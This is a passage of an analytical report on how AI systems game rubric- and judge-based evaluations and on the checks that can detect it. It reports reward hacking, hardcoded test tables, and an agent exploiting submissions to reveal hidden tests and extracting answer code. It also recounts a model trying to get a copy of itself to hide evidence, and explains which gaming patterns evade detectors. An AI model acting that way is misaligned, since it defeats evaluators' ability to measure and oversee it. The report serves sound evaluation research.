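All six runs used to test the agent contained gaming. Wang and colleagues also had two runs without gaming, but they don't report whether the agent would have raised a false alarm on them. The agent also needs the training log, which an outside evaluator rarely has.

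### Rubrics written by language models

Developers also use model-written rubrics as training rewards. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes two weaknesses of such rubrics. A rubric can omit a criterion. If it checks only that a response names Paris as the capital of France, a response that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks. A rubric can also leave a criterion underspecified. For instance, if it requires a definition without specifying what a correct one contains, a wrong definition passes.

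Their method, RubricArmor, looks for such gaps by having one model write a poor response that earns full marks and another revise the rubric to catch it. The revised rubrics picked the better of two responses 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the originals, and had hardly any more criteria. When the attacking model only described possible faults without writing a response, accuracy was just 71.7%, so reading a rubric critically seems to miss most of what trying to beat it reveals. Models trained on the revised rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons, including all those that controlled for length or style. Yang and colleagues rightly call this indirect evidence of less gaming.

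*ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests rubrics on questions that the supplied evidence can't answer, so an honest response has to say so. One question asks for a single percentage for the chance that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19, although the evidence includes no prevention trials. A model-written rubric gave full credit on one criterion for answering 0.0%, as though missing evidence were evidence of no effect. A response that asserted this figure scored 100 out of 100, and an honest one scored 36.

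In the main test, eleven models wrote rubrics, and an attacking model that could see each rubric wrote a response to score as high as possible. An attack succeeded if its response scored at least as high as the honest one and a separate checking model found that the response broke the task's written rules about which claims the evidence allows. Attacks succeeded on 8% to 26% of 150 tasks, depending on which model wrote the rubrics, and on 36% to 98% of 45 tasks selected for their difficulty. All 45 attacks failed against rubrics built directly from the written rules, but the checking model used the same rules, so this comparison is partly circular.

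The rates also depend heavily on which model does the checking. When three models checked the same rubrics, responses and scores for 45 tasks, the success rates were 33.3%, 66.7% and 75.6%. The benchmark is therefore better evidence that such gaps exist than of how common they are.

Unlike the other three studies, ImpossibleRubrics involved no training, and its attacker had instructions to win. Qin and colleagues also tried a milder test in which a model that couldn't see the rubric wrote five answers to each of 18 hard questions. Choosing the answer with the highest rubric score gave a rule-breaking answer 27.8% of the time, compared with 44.4% for a random choice. Whenever at least one of the five was honest, the highest-scoring answer was honest. A flawed rubric can therefore be useful for choosing among ordinary responses and still fail against responses written to beat it. Responses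 produced during reinforcement learning fall between these two kinds, and become more like the second as training continues.

### When a benchmark resembles the reward

The training experiments used small models, and the researchers knew the rewards. An evaluator who tests a finished system seldom knows which rewards were used to train it. These studies show how a benchmark could give misleading scores if its rubric or judge resembles the one used in training, but none shows that a current commercial system games a particular benchmark.

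About 76% of HealthBench's rubric weight also rewards a response for containing something. After training in medicine with the strong judge, the model's HealthBench score rose from 0.21 to 0.31. On the prompts where both kinds of comparison produced a winner, judges with the HealthBench rubric preferred the trained model 68% of the time, but judges without it preferred the original 57% of the time. This conflict is milder than on the training rubrics, where the weight was more lopsided, and the two judging prompts again differ. A reader who saw only the benchmark score would conclude that the model had become much better at medical advice.

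Training a system against the evaluation judge, or a similar one, can also invalidate corrections for the judge's errors. Suppose two systems each meet half the criteria. The evaluation judge wrongly accepts 10% of the criteria that an ordinary system fails to meet, so that system scores 0.55. The other system was trained against a similar judge, and the evaluation judge wrongly accepts 40% of the criteria it fails to meet, so it scores 0.70. If the evaluator measured the 10% rate on ordinary responses and applies the earlier correction to both scores, the first becomes 0.50, which is right, and the second becomes 0.67, which is too high. The correction assumes that the judge errs equally often for every system, but such training can raise the error rate for the trained system.

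Knowledge of a rubric can raise scores even without training. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical data, the panel gave the untrained model 0.25 when it saw only the question and 0.75 when its instructions included the criteria. Training on the question alone never brought it near 0.75. The responses written with the criteria did meet more of them, so the gain is more like memorising an answer than fooling the judge. A system that has seen a benchmark's published rubrics could gain in the same way, and its score would then be weak evidence of how it answers a question whose criteria nobody has written down.

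## Why reliability checks miss rubric gaming, and which checks can find it

Passing the usual reliability checks doesn't show that a benchmark's scores measure ability. If different judges give the same responses similar scores, the choice of judge hardly matters, and if the same systems come out on top on new tasks, the ranking isn't luck. But these results show only that the systems differ in some stable way, and a habit of gaming rubrics can be as stable as an ability.

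*BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, offers some evidence of this stability. A judge model labelled 50.9% of GPT-5.4's runs and 71.1% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's as gaming when each agent ran in its own software. When both agents ran in the same outside software, the figures were 58.0% and 67.0%, and neither change was statistically clear.

### Stable variance that isn't ability

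A simple model shows what such a habit does to a reliability coefficient:

score = ability + gaming + error

Suppose, for illustration, that ability has a variance of 1 across systems and error has a variance of 0.5. Without gaming, reliability is 1 / 1.5, or 0.67, and the correlation between score and ability is the square root of that, 0.82.

Now suppose the systems also differ in how much credit they gain by gaming, with a variance of 1 that is unrelated to ability. The stable variance is now 2 and the total is 2.5, so reliability rises to 0.80, which meets the conventional standard. But the correlation between score and ability falls to 1 / √2.5, or 0.63.

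Adding tasks reduces only the error. As tasks are added, reliability approaches 1, but the correlation with ability levels off at 0.71. The square root of reliability is an upper limit on the correlation between scores and any trait, but people often mistake it for the correlation with the trait they care about.

Gaming affects reliability and the ranking only if some systems gain more credit from it than others. If every system gained the same amount, all the scores would be too high, but reliability and the ranking would not change.

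### If abler systems also game more

The result changes if gaming is related to ability. The table keeps the same variances and varies only the correlation between ability and gaming.

| Gaming | Reliability | Correlation of score with ability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.67 | 0.82 |
| Greater in weaker systems (correlation −0.5) | 0.67 | 0.41 |
| Unrelated to ability | 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Greater in abler systems (correlation 0.5) | 0.86 | 0.80 |

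When weaker systems game more, reliability is exactly the same as without gaming, but the correlation between scores and ability is halved. When more capable systems game more, the ranking stays fairly accurate, but the scores exaggerate the differences between systems. In the last row, two systems that differ by 1 unit in ability differ by 1.5 units in score on average.

The evidence on which case is realistic is mixed. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, found more apparent gaming by weaker coding models. METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous capabilities, reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model, had the highest detected cheating rate of any public model it had tested with its standard agent software. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, does not infer a general effect of scale. It cites one comparison that suggests training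 matters, in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited loopholes in 0.6% of cases on a tool-use benchmark, while a version with further reinforcement learning did so in 13.9%.

### Judges with the same blind spot

Some gaming does show up in the variance components. Suppose a trick works on half of the judges an evaluator might use. With those judges the gaming credit has a variance of 1, and with the others it is zero. Averaged over all the judges, each system keeps half of its gaming credit, which adds 0.25 to the variance between systems. The disagreement between the judges who fall for the trick and those who don't adds another 0.25 to the system×judge component. If ability has a variance of 1 and the judges agree about everything else, the formula that Anand uses for the highest reliability possible with one judge gives these values:

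| Judges who fall for the trick | System variance | System×judge variance | Highest reliability with one judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Half | 1.25 | 0.25 | 0.83 |
| All | 2.00 | 0 | 1.00 |

The reliability coefficient is the same whether a trick fools every judge or none. So if judges agree about the systems, an evaluator can rule out only gaming that fools some judges but not others.

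Judges share many of their mistakes, so the last row is a realistic worry. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, asked GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 to pick the better of two responses in 400 pairs with known labels. The three come from different companies, and each matched the labels 91 to 93% of the time. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. A standard formula converts such a correlation into an equivalent number of independent judges:

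effective judges = judges / (1 + (judges − 1) × average error correlation)

For these three judges, the result is about 1.4.

Faulty labels could account for part of that correlation. If 4% of the labels were wrong, and each judge independently erred on 4% of pairs, the measured errors would correlate at about 0.46, because all three judges would usually be marked wrong together when the label was wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that randomly changing labels hardly affected their estimate for ten judges built from small open-weight models. But those judges were right only 63% of the time, so a few bad labels made up a much smaller share of their apparent errors.

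*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) used better labels, with 100 people labelling each of its 1,000 items. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Together they provided as much information as 2.2 independent judges would. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would be expected to produce fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The human annotators also disagreed on some items, so a model that departs from the majority label is not always clearly wrong.

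Neither study used responses written to fool judges. If anything, training should make shared errors more important, since a system gains the most from tricks that work on any grader. If the reference panel in the training experiments was fooled by the same trick as the training judge, the exploitation rate would not count it, and Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule this out.

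Combining very different judges helps somewhat. In Hossain and colleagues' data, the errors of frontier models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07. Adding five small models to six frontier models raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8. However, the mixed panel's majority vote was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three-company panel, so an evaluator may have to give up some accuracy to make the judges' errors more independent.

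### Response patterns that don't fit

A trick that fools every judge may still leave a trace if it works on some criteria and not on others. A *person-fit statistic* looks for such traces by measuring how probable a system's pattern of passes and failures is, given its estimated ability. (The name comes from human testing, where odd patterns can indicate copying or careless answers.)

Suppose two systems each pass three of five tasks. Under the Rasch model, both have an estimated ability of 0.59.

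| Difficulty of task | Chance of passing | System A | System B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| −2 | 0.93 | pass | fail |
| −1 | 0.83 | pass | fail |
| 0 | 0.64 | pass | pass |
| 1 | 0.40 | fail | pass |
| 2 | 0.20 | fail | pass |

The probability of A's pattern is 0.93 × 0.83 × 0.64 × 0.60 × 0.80, or 0.24. The probability of B's is 0.07 × 0.17 × 0.64 × 0.40 × 0.20, or 0.0006. The most common statistic, l_z, puts these on a standard scale:

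l_z = (log probability of the pattern − average log probability) / standard deviation

The average and standard deviation, here −2.53 and 1.11, are taken over the patterns that the model would produce at the same ability. The l_z is 1.0 for A and −4.4 for B. A strongly negative value means that the pattern is very unlikely under the model. The same calculation works for graded scores if the probability of a pass or failure is replaced by the probability of each observed score under a partial credit model.

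With sales reports, B could be an agent that leaves in duplicate rows and mixes currencies but gets credit for explaining the causes of a trend. This pattern would appear if the judge accepted confident prose in place of analysis, if an honest agent wrote well but handled data badly, or if the agent had seen solutions to the harder tasks. A low l_z is a reason to read the responses, but it doesn't show which explanation is right.

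Gaming that helps equally on every criterion leaves no such pattern. If a system with an ability of −0.41 gains 1 logit on all five tasks, it has exactly the same chances of passing as a system with an ability of 0.59 that doesn't game the rubric, so no statistic calculated from the passes and failures can distinguish them. Gaming that mainly helps on the easy criteria can also go undetected, because it makes the pattern more like A's.

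The estimated difficulties can be too low if most of the systems used to calibrate the tasks game the same criterion. Suppose a criterion's true difficulty is 2 logits, but nearly all the systems gain 3 logits on it through gaming. The fitting program will estimate its difficulty at about −1. An honest system that fails the criterion will then look as if it failed an easy one, so the statistic may flag the honest system instead of the systems that gamed the criterion.

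### Finding altered models on a safety benchmark

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues tested person-fit statistics on models they had altered. In this part of their 192-model study, they used 196 requests from HarmBench, a safety benchmark that gives a model credit for refusing harmful requests. They added an instruction telling each model that it was being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction applied to every request, only to the kind of harm on which the model was weakest, or only to requests that contained a trigger phrase.

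Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call this sandbagging, which usually means deliberate underperformance. Here the instruction raised the scores, so the experiment is closer to gaming than the name suggests.

The test flagged a run if its l_z was lower than that of 90% of 171 unaltered models, so by design it also flagged 10% of the unaltered models. It caught 90% of runs in which the model changed its behaviour on one kind of harm and 97% of those with a trigger phrase, but only 35% of runs in which the model was more cautious throughout. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues explain in a plain-language summary that such a model looks like an ordinary model with a different ability.

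Comparing a new 40-item test with an earlier estimate of the model's ability caught many of those cases. Caution on every request raised estimated ability by a median of 1.69 logits, and the comparison flagged 84% of these runs. Using both tests caught 94 to 97% of altered runs of every kind. But the comparison requires an estimate from before the change, and a system that has gamed every test since its release has no estimate free of gaming. A genuine improvement would also shift the estimate.

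A third test compares individual answers with stored ones to check whether a provider is still serving the same model. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues collected new answers from 16 services on 500 items and identified 13 of the 14 distinct models behind them. An evaluator can use this test to detect that a system has changed since it was last tested, but not to show that either version is honest.

When few systems game selectively, most of the test's flags can be false alarms. If 5 of 100 systems do so, a test that catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the honest ones will flag about 4.5 gaming systems and 9.5 honest ones, so about two thirds of its flags will be wrong. The altered models were following an instruction. Models trained to evade the statistic would probably be harder to catch, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues didn't test any.

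*Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) gives some reason to expect agents to game selectively. Rule-breaking depended heavily on the task. The auditing method flagged most runs on BFCL, a test of calling software functions, but no agent broke the rules on AIME 2025, a mathematics test. The models also used different methods. GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 accounted for 24 of the 36 violations, and in 22 of those they wrote training data from test questions they had seen fail. The GPT models had four violations, and in three they reran the same method with different random seeds and kept the best result. If loopholes exist on only some tasks, gaming also adds to the system×task component and lowers reliability, so it is easier to notice than gaming that works on every task.

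### Another panel, or no rubric

Person-fit statistics use only the scores, whereas other checks bring in new evidence. The most direct is to regrade the responses with a panel of different judges. Besides the experiments of Mahmoud and colleagues, one example is *Rubric Dropout*, in which Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 training steps, GPT-4o-mini and the stronger Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the model's answers to 1,000 prompts from HealthBench-Hard, which wasn't in the training data. Both scores rose at first. Claude's score then peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and declined, while GPT-4o-mini's climbed to 72%. The gap grew from 29 to 44 percentage points.

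Yang and colleagues point out that a fixed bias would move a judge's whole curve up or down equally, so it couldn't make one curve fall while the other rises. Constant error rates couldn't do so either. A judge that wrongly accepts 40% of unmet criteria will give inflated scores, but the scores will still fall when the answers get worse. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that Claude's errors may have changed as the answers changed, for instance if it became too harsh on a new style.

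An evaluator testing a finished system has no training curves, but can compare the usual judge's scores with the panel's across several systems. If the usual judge is generally lenient, its scores should exceed the panel's by a similar amount for every system. If the gap is far larger for one system, that system may have learned what the judge accepts.

A panel that applies the same rubric can't find what the rubric leaves out. To find those omissions, judges can rate responses without the rubric. In the training experiments, rating without the rubric reversed the preference for the trained medical model. The science results, graded the same way, were milder. Overall quality on a scale from 1 to 7 fell by 1.65 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.31 after training with the strong one. Even after training with the strong judge, the model's responses were preferred only 37.6%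 of the time by judges without the rubric.

But such judges have standards of their own, so someone who knows the work still has to decide which verdict is right.

### Hidden criteria and the balance of the rubric

Evaluators can also keep some criteria secret. Zhao and colleagues built 30 programming tasks, from a small file parser to an operating system kernel, each with two sets of tests. The agent could see and run the tests of single features. The hidden tests combined those features, as real use would, without adding any requirement that the task description lacked. The measure of gaming is

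gap = pass rate on visible tests − pass rate on hidden tests

Every agent passed nearly all the visible tests, but their scores on the hidden tests varied widely. Claude Code's visible and hidden scores differed by about 43 to 48 percentage points under all three search methods that Zhao and colleagues tried. One agent's 2,900-line "compiler" was really a table of memorised test inputs.

A memorised table is plainly gaming, but a gap between visible and hidden test scores can also come from ordinary bugs. If a program handles each of three features correctly 90% of the time, independently, it will handle all three together 73% of the time, a gap of 17 points. The larger gaps of weaker models in *SpecBench* may therefore partly reflect weaker programming. *Countdown-Code* (2026), another study of coding models, states that passing visible tests and failing hidden ones isn't enough to establish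 gaming, and uses a monitor to look for actual exploits. *BAITBENCH* found that most runs did at least slightly worse on hidden data, and that the gap was larger in runs labelled as gaming. But the judge saw the hidden scores when it assigned the labels, so the researchers treat this result as a consistency check, not as independent confirmation.

A rubric's hidden criteria could check whether the change named in a summary is really the largest, when the published criterion requires only that the summary name a change. Hidden criteria are most useful if somebody other than the rubric's author writes them, since the author may overlook the same faults twice. Yang and colleagues applied a related idea to training by leaving a random part of the rubric out of the reward at each step. On science questions, Claude's score late in training averaged 57.4% when they left out about half of the criteria,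 compared with 50.4% when they used them all. In medicine, the scores were 30.1% and 28.2%. This reduced the problem but did not solve it, since the science scores still fell by 16 points from their peak with half the criteria left out.

Evaluators can get some warning of rubric gaming from the published criteria alone by reporting two scores. One covers criteria that a response meets by including something, and the other covers criteria that require it to be correct or to avoid a fault. In Mahmoud and colleagues' data, only the first score improved with training. A system that isn't gaming the rubric might also improve its coverage first, so a difference between the scores needs further investigation. Most rubrics have few correctness criteria, which makes the second score imprecise. With 100 independent verdicts and a pass rate near 50%, its standard error is 5 percentage points, too large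 to detect the 2-point decline in Mahmoud and colleagues' study.

### Outcomes and transcripts

An outcome test checks whether the work serves its purpose. A program could recalculate a report's sales totals from the raw records, or a manager could try to answer three questions using only the report. Polished wording won't make a wrong total match the records. But many tasks have no outcome we can test soon or cheaply, and agents can exploit the tests themselves. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions on one task to reveal a hidden test suite, and extract hidden source code containing the expected answer on another.

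METR could describe these cases because it examined the model's actions as well as the final score. Transcripts can show how an agent got its credit, which no coefficient can. They are less informative when the exploit is in the wording of the response, such as the warm tone that Wang and colleagues trained a model to adopt.

*Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) distinguishes explicit gaming, where a model's written reasoning mentions the exploit, from implicit gaming, where the model uses a shortcut and writes plausible reasoning that hides it. People who read transcripts are much more likely to catch explicit gaming. METR has a similar concern. OpenAI told METR about incidents in which GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR warns that if later models show far fewer such incidents, they may have learned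 to avoid detection.

An evaluator who knows the loophole can get more direct evidence by closing it and rerunning the tasks. *EvalSafetyGap* recommends reporting whether the behaviour persists afterwards. A large fall in the score suggests that much of the credit depended on the loophole.

| Check | Gaming it can reveal | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Person-fit statistic | Credit on some criteria but not others | An even gain looks like ability |
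| Different judges, same rubric | Credit that only the usual judge would give | Shared blind spots and gaps in the rubric |
| Judging without the rubric | Faults that the rubric overlooks | The judges have preferences of their own |
| Hidden criteria | Work fitted to the published criteria | Honest systems can fail harder criteria |
| Separate scores for content and correctness | Added content without added accuracy | Few correctness criteria in most rubrics |
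| Outcome test | Work that looks finished but fails in use | Many tasks have no testable outcome |
| Reading transcripts | Forbidden actions and stated shortcuts | Plausible reasoning can hide a shortcut |
| Rerunning with the loophole closed | Credit that depended on that loophole | Somebody has to know the loophole |

Most evaluators can't run all eight checks on every response. Regrading a sample with different judges, with and without the rubric, checks for judge errors and gaps in the rubric. For agents, it also makes sense to run an outcome test where one exists, and to read the transcripts of high-scoring runs that fail it.

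### Scoring a run that broke the rules

Evaluators who find gaming must still decide how to score it. METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 shows how much that decision can affect the result. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The evaluation used more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR defines cheating as exploiting faults in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids.

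| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | More than 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these a robust measurement. The interval for the middle estimate is so wide because discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several long tasks, which are the most informative for a strong model. METR concluded from other evidence, including benchmark results from OpenAI, that the model wasn't far ahead of its rivals.

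These tasks had only two outcomes, success or failure. Partial credit requires the same choice and adds another option. Suppose a system makes 100 attempts. It averages 0.60 on the 80 where it doesn't game the rubric. On the other 20, the judge awards an average of 0.90, but only 0.30 of that is for criteria the system actually met.

| Rule | Average score |
| --- | --- |
| Accept the judge's scores | 0.66 |
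| Exclude the 20 attempts | 0.60 |
| Remove only the credit gained by gaming | 0.54 |
| Give the 20 attempts zero | 0.48 |

Zero credit suits a user who can't accept work that breaks the rules. But it is a poor estimate of ability, because a system that cheated might also have been able to do the task honestly. On a test for dangerous capabilities, this could make a system look safer than it is. Zero credit is also harsh when a response padded one criterion of a long rubric but met 20 others, and a response wrongly flagged for cheating loses all its credit.

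Excluding gamed attempts assumes that they resemble the rest, which is doubtful if systems game the tasks they can't do. Suppose a system would average 0.70 on easy tasks and 0.20 on hard ones without gaming, and a benchmark has equal numbers of both. Its overall average would be 0.45, but if it games half of the hard tasks and the evaluator drops those, the average rises to 0.53. An item response model can allow for the difficulty of the missing tasks. It can't correct for a system that, among tasks of equal difficulty, games the ones it would otherwise have failed, and it has little evidence about performance on hard tasks if none remain.

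Removing only the gamed credit keeps the most information, but somebody has to identify every wrongly credited criterion. If the checks catch only half of them, the score will still be too high.

The best default is therefore to report separately the average as judged, the average after removing the gamed credit, and the share of attempts with gaming, so that readers can apply a stricter rule if their use requires one. *EvalSafetyGap* adds that a report should state the rule for deciding what counts as an exploit, the number of independent runs, and whether the system could inspect the tests or the scoring code. METR also notes that the wording of the task and the prompts in the agent software can affect how often a model cheats, so the rate of gaming may change if those instructions change.
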